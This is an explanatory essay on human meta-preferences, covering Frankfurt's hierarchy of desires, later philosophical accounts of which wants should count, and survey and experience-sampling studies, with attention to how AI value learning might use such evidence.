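# What people want to want: evidence on human meta-preferences and its use in teaching AI systems human values

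## What a meta-preference is and why an AI might need to know it

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, which should win when they conflict, or how anyone may change or interpret them. Philosophers and economists have written about such attitudes since the 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject later, for a practical reason. Many AI systems infer what people want from records of what they do, but people do many things they would rather not want to do.

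Nadia, a hypothetical smoker, smokes when given a free choice. Her preference for smoking is a first-order preference, which is a preference about things in the world. She also wishes she didn't want cigarettes. This wish is a second-order preference because it is about one of her first-order preferences. If she also wants her desire to stay off cigarettes to be the one that determines what she does tonight, she has what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Endorsement is a person's approval of one of her own preferences after considering it. Nadia endorses her taste for long walks but not her taste for tobacco.

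Nadia has all of these attitudes at once, but a person can have one without the others. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but never wants to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Elijah Millgram in which a car salesman makes himself prefer the useless extras his brand sells, because liking them helps him sell them. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers how he acquired the preference and declines to act on it. Millgram concludes that the preference was never genuine. The case also suggests that a person can want to have a preference because it is useful, without thinking well of it.

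The literature mixes the terms "desire" and "preference". A desire has a single object, while a preference compares alternatives (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022, *Recognising the importance of preference change*). Frankfurt wrote about desires, and the economists who followed him wrote about preferences.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt asks what separates persons from other creatures. He looks for the answer in the structure of the will rather than in rationality, which was many philosophers' answer. He uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves someone to act. Other animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thought second-order volitions were essential to being a person. These are a person's views about which desire should move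 them to act.

Frankfurt began by showing how little the statement "A wants to X" conveys. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, the statement can be true even if A is unaware of the want, believes she lacks it, also wants to refrain from X, or would rather die than X. He then described three people with the same addiction.

The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and she sides with abstaining. She struggles against the craving but takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thought she could meaningfully claim that the force moving her to take it is not her own. The political theorist Christian Rostbøll explains that such an addict does want the drug, since otherwise she would not be an addict, but Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires lets us add that she does not want to want it.

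The willing addict has the same craving and is pleased with it. If it began to fade, he would do what he could to get it back.

The wanton addict may feel the same conflict between wanting to take the drug and wanting to leave it alone, but he does not care which desire moves him to act. A wanton can still be clever about getting what he wants. Frankfurt counted all non-human animals as wantons, along with young children and some adults.

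Frankfurt used the three addicts to argue about free will. In his view, the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it, but he takes the drug freely, because he wants that craving to move him. For anyone trying to find out what people want to want, it matters more that all three addicts take the drug. The unwilling addict's struggle may show up elsewhere, such as in an appointment at a clinic, but nobody could tell the three apart by counting doses. The cases are thought experiments, so they don't show how many real smokers or drinkers resemble each addict.

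### Ranking one's own preferences

Three years later the philosopher Richard Jeffrey put the unwilling smoker into the notation of decision theory. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits him with the first formal illustration of the idea. Let S stand for smoking, A for abstaining, and ≻ for "ranks above". Jeffrey's heavy smoker has both of these preferences:

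S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

The lines are consistent because the first compares two acts, while the second compares two ways of ranking those acts. The smoker would rather have the ranking he lacks.

Ji takes preferring a preference to mean preferring to *behave* as if one held it, and separates this from a wish about one's state of mind. For example, a killer who has decided not to kill may still wish the urge would go away. Ji makes finer distinctions with the example of Amy, who finds the dishes unwashed. She may mind the mess itself, her husband's choice to leave it, or the fact that he would dislike washing up even if he did it willingly. If Nadia stops smoking but still craves cigarettes, she has what she wanted on Ji's reading, but not if she wanted to lose the craving. A survey that asks smokers whether they "want to want" cigarettes could measure either attitude.

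Jeffrey's notation gives an order and no sense of how much a preference is worth having. The Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén proposed a measure in 1980, with a thought experiment that Ji retells. A patient ranks orange juice above grape juice, grape juice above water, and water above gasoline. Brain surgery will destroy either his ability to tell water from gasoline or his ability to tell the two juices apart, and the surgeon asks which preference he would like to keep. He keeps water over gasoline, obviously. Halldén's rule is that preferring x₁ to y₁ is more worth having than preferring x₂ to y₂ exactly when

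v(x₁) − v(y₁) > v(x₂) − v(y₂),

where v is the value the person puts on each option. The rule has a limit that Ji points out: it scores only preferences the patient already holds, and so assumes that those are the ones he ought to have. It has no room for Nadia, who wants one of hers reversed.

The economist Amartya Sen arrived at a similar structure by criticizing standard economic theory, which gives each person one preference ordering and uses it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He thought a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed instead that a person could have several orderings of the same options and a ranking of those orderings. Silva-Leander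 (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, quotes Sen as calling such rankings "metarankings" and saying that they reflect what someone "would like his preference to be".

Suppose Nadia receives an unexpected £300. She can keep it, give it to her brother, who is behind on his rent, or send it to a charity that helps strangers.

| Ordering | First | Second | Third | Place in Nadia's meta-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
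| Moral | Charity | Brother | Keep | 1 |
| Sympathetic | Brother | Keep | Charity | 2 |
| Selfish | Keep | Brother | Charity | 3 |

She gives the money to her brother, acting on the sympathetic ordering, though she would rather be someone who acted on the moral one. Each row of the table shows one ordering of the options, and the last column shows how she ranks those orderings.

If the charity were not an option, she could only keep the money or help her brother. The moral and the sympathetic orderings both favour her brother, so someone who sees the gift cannot tell which one led to it. Silva-Leander makes a related point formally. The economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference holds that if a person chooses x when y was available, she does not prefer y to x. That inference works only if a single motive lies behind every choice. When Silva-Leander allows two motives, self-interest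 and moral reasoning, a choice of x shows that at least one of them favoured x. Without further information, each is equally likely to have led to the choice.

Silva-Leander uses "meta-preference" for an ordering of options that members of a group share when they take the view of their common interest. This corresponds to the moral row of the table, not the last column. Ji makes a similar objection to Sen and the economist Albert Hirschman, arguing that their second-order preferences were technically first-order preferences for higher scores on a scale of morality. The objection seems too strong against Sen, whose gloss plainly has a person ranking her own preferences, but it is a fair warning that a study with "meta-preference" in its title may have measured moral opinions.

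### Three kinds of meta-preference

Nadia's wish to be rid of her craving is a wish about which preferences to have. People have such wishes about more than their vices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a daydreamer who would rather not prefer things that cannot happen, and Franklin and colleagues mention people who notice their own sexist or racist instincts and want to be rid of them.

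A person may instead accept that she has competing preferences and care about *which should win*. Nadia wants a cigarette and also wants to run ten kilometres in the spring. She might be content to crave tobacco for life as long as her desire to run wins on weekday evenings. Frankfurt's second-order volitions are meta-preferences of this kind, as is an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Franklin and colleagues add that people also care about how much they must give up for one preference to beat another. They warn that the higher preference should not win automatically, because a weak meta-preference should not override a strong first-order one. Philosophers disagree about how much authority higher-order preferences deserve.

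The remaining kind concerns *how one's preferences may be changed or interpreted*. Nadia would be glad if a frank talk with her doctor put her off smoking. She would be angry to learn that an app had done it by slipping hidden messages into her evening videos, even though the craving she disliked had gone and she now chose running every time. Franklin and colleagues call such attitudes "preference-change preferences" and list them alongside meta-preferences, but they are still preferences about preferences, so the broader term covers them. A person can also have views about how her preferences should be interpreted, such as whether her late-night purchases or her New Year's resolutions are the better guide to what she wants.

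Distinguishing between kinds of meta-preference helps in interpreting the evidence. A study that finds smokers wish they did not want cigarettes provides evidence about which preferences they would like to have, but not about whether they would let a government, an employer or a piece of software change their preferences.

### Value learning

An engineer can build an AI system by writing down its goal. This works for chess, where the rules define winning, but works badly for a task such as "help this person live well", which nobody knows how to write down in full. In value learning, the system instead infers what people value from evidence about them, and these inferred values replace the fixed goal.

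The most familiar technology related to this idea is the recommender system, which picks songs, videos and products. As Franklin and colleagues describe it, a platform records what each user has played, bought or clicked, and fits a model that predicts what the user will choose next. Where one person's record is thin, collaborative filtering fills the gaps with data from users who have behaved similarly. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method from robotics and AI research, makes explicit the underlying assumption that behaviour reflects values. It looks for the values that would make the observed behaviour rational, or rational apart from some random error. People can also state their preferences, for instance by rating a film, but Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have widely abandoned systems using such ratings because they predicted behaviour less well. The loss may be smaller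 than it sounds, because a "like" records whether someone approves of a film, not whether they approve of wanting to watch it.

Clicks and choices alone don't show whether a person endorses a want or regrets it. Suppose Nadia's neighbour also smokes on six evenings out of seven and is perfectly happy about it. A common model of a noisily rational chooser sets the odds of smoking at exp(β[u(smoke) − u(abstain)]), where u is the value of each option to the person and β is how reliably she picks what she values more. If β is the same for both neighbours, odds of six to one imply that each values smoking over abstaining by about 1.79/β. The model treats the seventh evening as random error, though for Nadia it may have been the one evening when the desire she sides with won. Another year of evenings would only make the shared estimate more precise. A different β for Nadia would change her estimate,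 but nothing in the record shows that she needs one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in 2018. In Ji's model, too, a second-order preference produces the same behaviour as a first-order one as long as the menu of options stays fixed. To tell the neighbours apart, a system would need other evidence, such as what they say about their smoking or whether they try to put cigarettes out of their own reach.

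Some researchers would go beyond the preferences people now report and extrapolate, which means working out what a person would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more reflection. To extrapolate Nadia's preferences, they might ask what she would choose if she understood her own risk of lung disease and had a quiet week to think about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal for what a powerful AI should act on, applies the idea to humanity as a whole.

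The philosopher Richard Arneson specified the better conditions as thorough deliberation with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there seems to be no easy way to determine what a given person would prefer in that state. Franklin and colleagues object that the list of conditions itself expresses a meta-preference. Many people would accept calm and full information as the right conditions. Others feel that their true preferences come out in the emotional parts of their lives, and an extrapolation that begins by calming them down excludes the evidence they trust most.

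## Which of a person's wants should count: the philosophical accounts

Suppose a perfect survey established that Nadia wants a cigarette tonight and also wants not to want one. A doctor or a piece of software still could not tell from those two facts which want to act on. Anyone who sides with the second-order preference also assumes that what people want to want has more authority than what they merely want. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this assumption is true and what would make it true. On some accounts, Nadia's wish to be rid of the craving settles the matter. On others, it is one consideration among several, or needs correcting before anyone relies on it, or gives her a reason to see a doctor but no reason to skip tonight's cigarette.

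### Frankfurt's case and Watson's objection

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Frankfurt wrote that the unwilling addict, by forming a second-order volition, makes one of his conflicting desires "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. On this view, second-order volitions have authority because they express which desires a person identifies with, even if the person is foolish. Frankfurt added in a footnote that someone can form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that they need not express a moral judgement.

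Frankfurt later applied his account to decisions in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005). He thought that a desire gives a person only the problem of whether to accept it as his own or disown it. Many philosophers hold instead that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. In Frankfurt's example, a father suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill the son he loves. On the common view, he has a weak reason to do so, which stronger reasons outweigh. Frankfurt found this preposterous and thought the father had no reason to do it at all. On his account, a disowned desire therefore has no place in a person's ranking, not even a low one. That seems right for the father but less so for most smokers. Nadia may wish her craving away and still count the pleasure of a cigarette as a small point in favour of smoking.

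The best-known objection comes from Gary Watson's "Free Agency" (1975). Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order desires. They are desires too, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". If Nadia's craving has no authority until a second-order desire approves of it, then the second-order desire seems to need approval from a third-order one, and so on. The chain either never ends or stops arbitrarily.

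Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He argued in 1971 that common sense and fatigue keep most people from forming desires of very high orders. He added that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson thought this reply either failed or conceded the point. If decisive commitment settles which desires count, their order is irrelevant. People can also commit themselves to a course of action without considering their desires.

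Watson distinguished between desiring and valuing, rather than between higher and lower desires. A mother with a bawling child in the bath may have a sudden urge to drown it, yet place no value on doing so, not even a small value that others outweigh. Her values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. In Watson's view, valuing usually comes before second-order preferences. Nadia judges that running in the spring is worth more than smoking, so she wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does. Her second-order preference follows from that judgement about what to do and has no authority apart from it.

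If Watson is right, a survey should ask people what they think is worth doing, and treat their answers about what they want to want as indirect evidence. In one of his examples, a woman brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may recoil from it and feel guilty, though she now sees no justification for staying married. If asked whether she wants to want a divorce, her answer might reflect her upbringing rather than her judgement. But Watson's proposal is also hard to apply. He conceded that a strong desire can temporarily influence what someone claims to value, and that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good. He also thought it would be hard to distinguish valuing from desiring by behaviour, since a person who values something is disposed to try to get it.

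### Identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt came to agree that a desire has no authority merely because it is of a higher order. Rostbøll traces two later attempts to say what else it needs. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compared a person who stops reflecting to someone who stops checking a sum. She could check the answer forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she finds no conflict, has no doubt, and expects every further check to agree. Likewise, Nadia can stop at her second-order volition if nothing in her opposes it and she expects more reflection only to confirm it.

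The comparison helps Frankfurt with the regress, but it is weaker as a defence of authority. Confidence in a sum matters because the sum has a right answer regardless of anyone's confidence. Frankfurt thought there was no such independent answer about what is important to a person, since things are important to people only because of what they care about. Nadia's unreserved commitment to abstaining would then show that she has made up her mind, but not that she is right to abstain.

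People can also make decisions they don't identify with, and in "The Faintest Passion" (1992) Frankfurt stopped relying on decision. He instead required that a person be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. Because satisfaction is the absence of a wish for change, it needs no further attitude to approve it, and the regress does not start. Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person now closely resembles the wanton, who also has no interest in changing which desire moves him. He argues that to tell them apart we need to know how the person came to be satisfied, which Frankfurt's theory deliberately leaves out. Frankfurt described the unity of a free will as "purely structural", and thought that outside causes or blind chance could produce it. If a skilled advertiser made Nadia wholehearted about smoking, her will would have the same structure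 as that of someone who had thought the matter through.

Other critics doubt that disowning a desire is healthy. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts an argument by the philosopher David Velleman about one of Freud's patients, the "Rat Man", who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought he suffered "not from the disease of ambivalence, but from something like Frankfurt's cure". Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person who disowns a desire may be fully aware of it. His reply answers the comparison with Freud's patient but does not show that the disowned desire has stopped being part of the person.

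Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them when making plans, so he reminds himself to go back and consider them. His wife could reasonably wish for a husband who thought of her without the reminder. She cares about his spontaneous reactions as well as his considered view, and Scanlon thinks it would be odd to say that those reactions aren't fully his. He also suggests that over twenty-five years Frankfurt moved from asking which desires a person is responsible for to asking what makes a mind healthy. Wholeheartedness may be a good state to be in without being a test of which wants are a person's own.

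### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy, drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck shares his society's belief that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe, but when he meets two armed slave hunters, he cannot get the words out and tells them the man on the raft is white. Afterwards he blames himself for his weakness.

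Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement akrasia. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, uses "inverse akrasia" for cases in which the act is right and the judgement wrong. In her reading, Huck cannot betray Jim because he has spent days noticing, without ever putting it into words, that Jim talks, jokes and worries much as he does. She thinks Huck deserves credit for responding to a good moral reason, even though he doesn't recognise it as one. Jonathan Bennett had earlier attributed Huck's conduct to sympathy. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, used the case to argue against theories that identify a person with her reflective judgement or higher-order volitions. They proposed that praise and blame depend on how deep the relevant beliefs and desires are and how little they conflict with the person's other deep attitudes, so a deep desire she never endorsed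 can count for more than a shallow endorsement.

Twain's Huck has a moral belief about what to do and is ashamed of failing to act on it. This is not quite a second-order preference, but his shame suggests that he wanted his conscience to determine what he did, which would be a second-order volition.

It is doubtful that the novel supports Arpaly. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the novel's last chapters, where Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer draw out Jim's captivity for three weeks as a game. They fill Jim's cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick trick works. Clarke concludes that Huck probably never saw Jim as a person in Arpaly's sense, and that he lacked conscious moral deliberation, which he had given up as too much trouble.

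Arpaly's point doesn't depend on the example of Huck. She also mentions a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. Few people would want him to become as selfish as his principles recommend. Such cases are good evidence that people can endorse the worse of two motives. But they concern moral praise, so they don't show that unendorsed desires are a good guide to what is in someone's interest. Experiments on the "true self" can show how many people share Arpaly's verdict, but not whether it is correct.

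### Correcting the preference first

Huck's conscience had absorbed false ideas about Jim, so perhaps a person's attitudes should have authority only after they have been corrected. Frankfurt left this possibility open in a footnote, where he declined to discuss whether importance depends on what people do care about or on what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. Richard Brandt in 1979, Peter Railton in 1986 and David Lewis in 1989 had already worked out versions of the idea, each of which can be written as a procedure.

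| Account | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | A person's desires and the relevant facts | She pictures the facts vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they bear on the desire | The desires that survive, and any new ones |
| Railton | A person, her circumstances and full information about both | A fully informed version of her, free of errors in reasoning, considers her situation | What that version would want the actual person to want |
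| Lewis | Something that may or may not be a value | She imagines as fully as possible what it would be like | Whether she would be disposed to desire to desire it |

Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive it. He ruled out praise, blame, rewards and loaded language so that only facts could change the desire. He based his expectations on the psychology of learning. For example, a man who avoids all dogs because one bit him should lose the aversion if he keeps bringing to mind how rarely dogs bite. Brandt accepted the awkward consequence that a desire too deeply fixed for any information to change counts as rational. Nadia's craving has a physical basis and may well outlast repeated vivid thoughts about lung disease. It would then count as rational even though she wants to lose it, because the test doesn't consider which desires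 she wants to have.

Velleman raised another difficulty in 1988. The same fact can be presented as a statistic, a photograph or a story, and these may move people differently. "Vividly" does not specify which form to use, so which desires survive could depend on the form chosen.

Railton does ask about wanting to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk, partly because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie, acting as his advisor, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton uses an advisor, instead of simply asking what a fully informed person would want for himself, because knowledge can remove wants that are useful to someone without it. Someone who already knows the train times has no wish to look them up, but it may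 still be good for an ignorant traveller to want to.

Lewis defined valuing as a second-order attitude, the desire to desire something. A thoughtful addict may desire his high without valuing it. On his theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means grasping as vividly as we can what it would be like. Lewis left open how many people "we" includes. If people would still differ under that condition, then things are values only relative to some group.

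Railton and Lewis both give reasons to study second-order preferences, but on their accounts only the preferences a person would have under better conditions count. A survey records what Nadia wants to want today, given what she happens to know and have in mind. Her answer is evidence of what she would want to want under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence the more those conditions would change it.

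### Can anyone be the advisor?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that the fully informed person may be impossible. To advise Nadia on how to live, her advisor must compare the lives open to her, but people can learn what some lives are like only by living them. Some of these lives also depend on ignorance, such as Sobel's example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society holds for her. Someone who knows all the options can't learn firsthand what that life is like.

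The advisor might live each life in turn, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel therefore considered giving her amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a sheltered life among a thousand others is unlike living it, and the shock of recovering so many lives might leave her unable to advise anyone. Her verdict could also change over time, with no way to decide which verdict counts. In another of Sobel's cases, the advisor is so used to her own superior condition that she sees Nadia's life as we might see life after severe brain damage, and thinks Nadia would be better off dead.

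Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person's character affects what she can appreciate, so a timid person and a reckless one appreciate different things in the same facts. An advisor who could appreciate every life would have to lose the traits that make Nadia who she is, and Nadia might reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different from her should bind her.

One reply requires the advisor to know less. To advise Nadia about cigarettes, an advisor must compare Nadia's life as a smoker with her life as a former smoker, and many people have experienced both kinds of life. The advisor need not know what it is like to be Amish. This reply works well for smoking but badly for choices that change a person deeply, such as whether to have children or join a religious order. Another reply treats the advisor's wishes as evidence of what is good for Nadia, rather than as what *defines* it. An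 imperfect advisor may then be wrong about what is good for her, but that may be tolerable. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson defend coherent extrapolated volition against Sobel partly in this way.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise. Idealising usually makes sense because better conditions help people get an independent fact right, as good light helps them read a thermometer. A philosopher who thinks that something is good for Nadia *because* her informed self would want it cannot give this reason, since on that view there is no prior fact for her informed self to get right. The ideal conditions then look as if they were chosen to avoid embarrassing results.

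Sobel, who had attacked the idea of the fully informed advisor, defended idealisation against this objection in 2009. In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. Information ensures that a person's attitude is about the thing itself, not what they have mistaken it for. This is a good reason to correct false beliefs, but a weaker reason for the other conditions on the philosophers' lists, such as calm or repeated, vivid imagining, because an excited person may know perfectly well what is in the glass. A defender could reply that people want others to judge them by their calmer moments, but that is another meta-preference, so Watson's question about authority applies to it too.

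### What a second-order preference recommends

In 2011, Donald Bruckner assumed that ordinary preferences give people reasons to act and asked what second-order preferences add. He rejected both the view that they override first-order preferences and the milder view that approving of a first-order preference gives it extra force. Giving second-order preferences weight of their own may count the same reason twice. If Nadia wants not to want cigarettes because smoking harms her lungs, that harm already counts against smoking, and it is hard to see why her wish should count against it again.

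Bruckner concluded that second-order preferences bear only on actions that change or maintain first-order preferences. They belong in the same ordering as everything else a person cares about, an idea he developed from Jeffrey's work. Having a craving or being free of it is one more feature of the world that Nadia can rank. With invented numbers, the value she puts on an evening might be:

| | With the craving | Without the craving |
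|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 6 | 1 |
| She abstains | 4 | 10 |

While she has the craving, smoking scores 2 points higher than abstaining. A treatment that removed the craving would raise her score from 6 to 10, so she has a good reason to get it. Her second-order preference leads her to seek treatment, but by itself it gives her no reason to abstain tonight.

It does give her one if abstaining helps wear the craving down. Suppose abstaining tonight raises her chance of being free of the craving for the next 365 evenings by *p*, and that otherwise she will smoke on all of them. The expected gain is 365 × 4 × *p*, which exceeds tonight's loss of 2 when *p* is above about 0.14 percent. On this view, what Nadia should do tonight depends largely on how cravings fade.

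Frankfurt would object that the table gives the craving a standing she has denied it. Bruckner has a partial answer, because he separates a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference. He cites a case from the philosopher A. C. W. Bethel, in which someone wants a Porsche and also wants to be rid of that desire. On reflection, the person decides to get rid of the second desire instead, because it is spoiling his fun. A survey could accurately record that he wished he didn't want a Porsche, but this would be the opposite of his considered view.

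### Which premises evidence can test

Several of the premises in these arguments are empirical:

- People have second-order preferences that are stable enough to guide action, and do not simply produce them when a researcher asks.
- Information changes desires predictably, whatever the order or form in which people receive it. Brandt's procedure needs this in order to give one answer, and so does any attempt to estimate what Railton's advisor would want.
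- People who feel settled about a desire would stay settled if they reflected further, as Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic assumes.
- People can imagine unfamiliar lives well enough to compare them.
- Acting against an unwanted desire weakens it.

No experiment can settle these others:

- A person's endorsement gives a desire authority, even when she endorses the worse one.
- A disowned desire counts for nothing, rather than for a little.
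- Calm, full information and vivid imagination are the right conditions for consulting someone.
- The wishes of a better-informed self bind a person who would not recognise herself in them.
- A preference counts for less if someone else manipulated her into having it.

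## Asking people what they want to want

The obvious way to find out Nadia's second-order preference is to ask her. Psychologists have asked many thousands of people related questions, though seldom in Frankfurt's terms. Some ask people whether they would like to hold a different attitude. Others ask how people want their personalities to change. Still others interrupt people during the day to ask whether a current desire conflicts with their goals. The question about attitudes comes closest to asking about a second-order preference.

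### Actual and desired attitudes

In social psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation of something on a scale from negative to positive. *Wanting other attitudes* (DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014) measured both the attitudes people had and the attitudes they wanted. In one version, 133 Stanford students rated exercising from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). They then read that some people would like to hold a different attitude and others would not, and said whether theirs was "the same or different from the attitude you would like to have". Students who answered "different" said whether they wanted to be more positive or more negative, and by how much, from 1 (slightly) to 9 (extremely). That number is their discrepancy score, and students who answered "same" score 0. Half of the students (67) wanted a different attitude, and all but two of them wanted to feel more positive about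 exercise.

In the other version, people rate the same thing three times from −4 to +4. They give the attitude they "ACTUALLY have", the one they "IDEALLY would like to have" and the one they "SHOULD or OUGHT to hold". The researchers average the ideal and ought ratings to get a desired attitude, then calculate:

discrepancy = | actual − (ideal + ought) / 2 |

If Nadia rates smoking at +2, would ideally rate it at −4 and thinks she should rate it at −3, her desired attitude is −3.5 and her discrepancy is 5.5.

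This formula mixes what people want with what they feel obliged to want. Suppose someone is neutral about abortion, would ideally be at +3 and feels she ought to be at −3. Her score is zero, as if she were content with her attitude. DeMarree and colleagues warn against averaging in such cases. They also asked 107 students what attitude to capital punishment they simply "desired". The students' ideal ratings predicted their answers about twice as strongly as their ought ratings did. The ideal rating on its own therefore seems the better measure of second-order preferences. Engineers have also used ideal ratings to train a recommender system.

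With the three-rating version, DeMarree and colleagues asked 105 Ohio State University students about ten topics:

| Attitude towards | Wanted a different attitude | Of those, wanted a more positive one |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 67% | 97% |
| Hillary Clinton | 63% | 62% |
| The Iraq war | 59% | 74% |
| John McCain | 54% | 63% |
| Walmart | 54% | 30% |
| African Americans | 52% | 96% |
| Abortion | 49% | 29% |
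| Gay marriage | 46% | 77% |
| Using condoms | 44% | 76% |
| Exercising | 39% | 93% |

Most of the gaps were small, about one point on average when the students with no gap are included. In 62 percent of cases where a student wanted a different attitude, the attitude they wanted was on the same side of neutral as the one they had. They wanted to like something more, or dislike it more. Jeffrey's smoker, who would like his ranking reversed, is therefore in a minority even among people who want a different attitude.

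In *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies*, Wheeler and DeMarree (2019) found that nearly 50 percent of people wanted a different attitude on the median topic. The share ranged from 16 percent for attitudes to nudity to 77 percent for college students' attitudes to exams. These percentages depend on the sample. When DeMarree and colleagues asked a second Stanford group, which included staff, the exercise question, only 29 percent wanted a different attitude. The wording may also matter, since the instructions told people that "even small differences are important".

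Wheeler and DeMarree link their measure to Frankfurt's paper. The link is reasonable because someone who wants to like exercise more has a wish about one of her own evaluations. But an attitude, like a desire, concerns one thing at a time, so Nadia could want to like running more without wanting to prefer it to smoking.

Some evidence suggests that people's answers reflect more than politeness towards the researcher. The larger the discrepancy, the more conflicted, confused and undecided people said they felt. This held after DeMarree and colleagues controlled for the mixed feelings people already reported about the topic and, in a study of safe sex, for disagreement with a romantic partner. Discrepancies also affected how well current attitudes predicted people's plans. In the second Stanford group, the more students and staff liked exercise, the more days they intended to exercise in the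 coming week, but this link was weaker among those who wished they felt differently about exercise.

Desired attitudes are also easy to influence. DeMarree and colleagues asked 90 Americans about a tax on junk food and then gave them false feedback. Some read that people who shared their opinion tended to think independently and manage their lives well, while others read this about people with a different opinion. The average discrepancy between actual and desired attitudes was 0.59 in the first group and 1.61 in the second. The study does not show how long the effect lasted, but it gives reason to doubt that second-order preferences are steadier than first-order ones.

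### Goals to change one's personality

A larger body of research asks people what sort of person they want to be. Hudson and Roberts (2014), in *Goals to change personality traits*, developed the Change Goals Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire based on the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. *Exploring Personality Goal Motives* quotes one item, "I want to be someone who is more talkative". Answers run from "much less than I currently am" to "much more than I currently am". Later researchers have scored similar answers from −2 to +2, with 0 for no change.

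The researcher doesn't calculate a discrepancy here, because each person has already compared herself with who she would like to be. The score shows how much she wants to change, but not where she wants to end up. An honest woman who wants to stay that way scores 0 on honesty, and so does a habitual liar who doesn't want to change.

Almost everyone wants some change. *An Examination of Trait Change Goals Across Adulthood* covers 6,800 adults between 18 and 70. At every age, at least 78 percent wanted to increase each of the five traits. Young adults wanted slightly larger changes than older adults did.

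Whether a change goal is a second-order preference depends on the trait. Someone who wants to become more compassionate partly wants to care more about other people's troubles, which is a wish about their own preferences. Someone who wants to be less anxious mostly wants to feel better, and someone who wants to be more talkative may only want to behave differently. It is safer to treat change goals as closely related to second-order preferences, and to consider each trait separately.

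People's goals for changing their personality add information to a record of their behaviour. Hudson and Roberts also ran three daily-diary studies, in which people who wanted more of a trait tended to show less of it in everyday life.

### Desires and conflict through the day

In experience sampling, people report what they want at moments they haven't chosen, rather than summing themselves up as they would in a questionnaire. For *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (2012), Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister lent smartphones to 208 people in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students. The phones signalled seven times a day for a week. Each time, people said whether they felt a desire or had felt one in the past half hour. If so, they chose its type from a list that included eating, sleep, tobacco and media use. They rated its strength from 0 (no desire at all)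 to 7 (irresistible) and its conflict with their other goals from 0 (no conflict at all) to 4 (very high conflict). They also picked the conflicting goals from a list of 20, and said whether they had tried to resist the desire and whether they had acted on it.

The final sample of 205 people reported 7,827 desires, most of which conflicted little with their other goals. Desires to eat had an average conflict rating of 0.84, and desires for non-alcoholic drinks only 0.37. Desires for sleep had one of the highest ratings, at 1.69, and people tried to resist 61 percent of them. Contrary to the usual picture of addiction, desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, but desires for tobacco conflicted with other goals more than most. People were worst at resisting media use, giving in 42 percent of the times they tried to resist.

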